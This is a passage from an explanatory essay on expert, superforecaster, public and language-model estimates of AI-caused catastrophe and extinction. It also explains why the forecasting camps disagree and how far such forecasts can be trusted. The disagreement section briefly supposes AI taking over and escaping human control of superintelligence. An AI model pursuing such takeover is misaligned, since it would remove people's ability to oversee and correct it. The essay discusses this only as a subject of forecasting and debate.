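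Most of the panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The forecasts fall to a few percent for an event that kills 800 million people, and LEAP gives no figure for one that kills ten million.

Some alarming headlines rely on definitions of catastrophe that include financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if things carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Severe enough damage to democracy or privacy also counted, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by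 2030, Experts Warn*. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are compatible with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030.

Polls of the public are harder still to interpret. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet the median public respondent in the LEAP survey gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The samples and time periods differ, but it is hard to believe that most people consider the destruction of humanity likely and a far smaller disaster unlikely. Many of those who answered "somewhat likely" were probably expressing unease rather than a probability above 50%.

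### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out what divided them. All the worried participants were specialists in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

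About eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow the groups' disagreement. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so the participants expected to keep disagreeing for years.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being. This question allowed more time and covered more outcomes, so it isn't clear which change brought the answers together. The sceptics evidently weren't confident that AI would turn out well, but many of them seem to have doubted that it could do so much damage so soon.

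In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the same divisions in public debate. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to classify each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. When they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs.

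Guests on the two sides mostly disagreed about causes and what will happen, and rarely about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

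This is only one podcast, and its host chose the guests. The models also had to infer unstated premises, since 76% of the conclusions in the podcast depended on at least one. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The findings fit those of the institute's experiment, and Koçak and colleagues interpret the disagreement there, too, as one about causes and forecasts. That is mildly encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle such disputes. But both studies treat existential risk as a single topic, and don't separate people who doubt that AI will take over from people who doubt that it would then kill everyone.

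### How much the forecasts are worth

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within a few years, and they haven't done well on AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. This doesn't show that the experts are better at predicting extinction, which is a different skill from predicting test scores. But both groups in the LEAP survey said faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely, so if they underestimated progress, then by their own reasoning their estimates of the risk were too low.

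Nobody can check the extinction forecasts themselves in the usual way, as Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)*. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to score them, and survival is only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose you consider two forecasters equally credible, and one gives extinction a 1% chance in the next decade while the other gives it 10%. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the more optimistic forecaster should rise only from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%.

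*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that such numbers come from no validated method and make vague intuitions look like measurements. The essay doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises LEAP. The essay is right that "10%" shouldn't carry authority just because it is a number. But a government that ignores every estimate is still acting as if the risk were small, and no validated method supports that view either.

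In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly says that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless", but thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. We can't tell from surveys whether she is right about the superforecasters, but they do show that informed people's estimates range from well below 1% to well above 25%, and that only a minority of AI researchers are nearly certain of doom. This counts against treating either extreme as common knowledge, although a minority can be right about something that has never happened.

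Forecasts by AI models add less evidence than they seem to. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the answers centred on about 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the institute's new dashboard, on which several leading models forecast catastrophes. These models learned from much the same human writing, including people's own estimates of the risk, so agreement among 241 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately.
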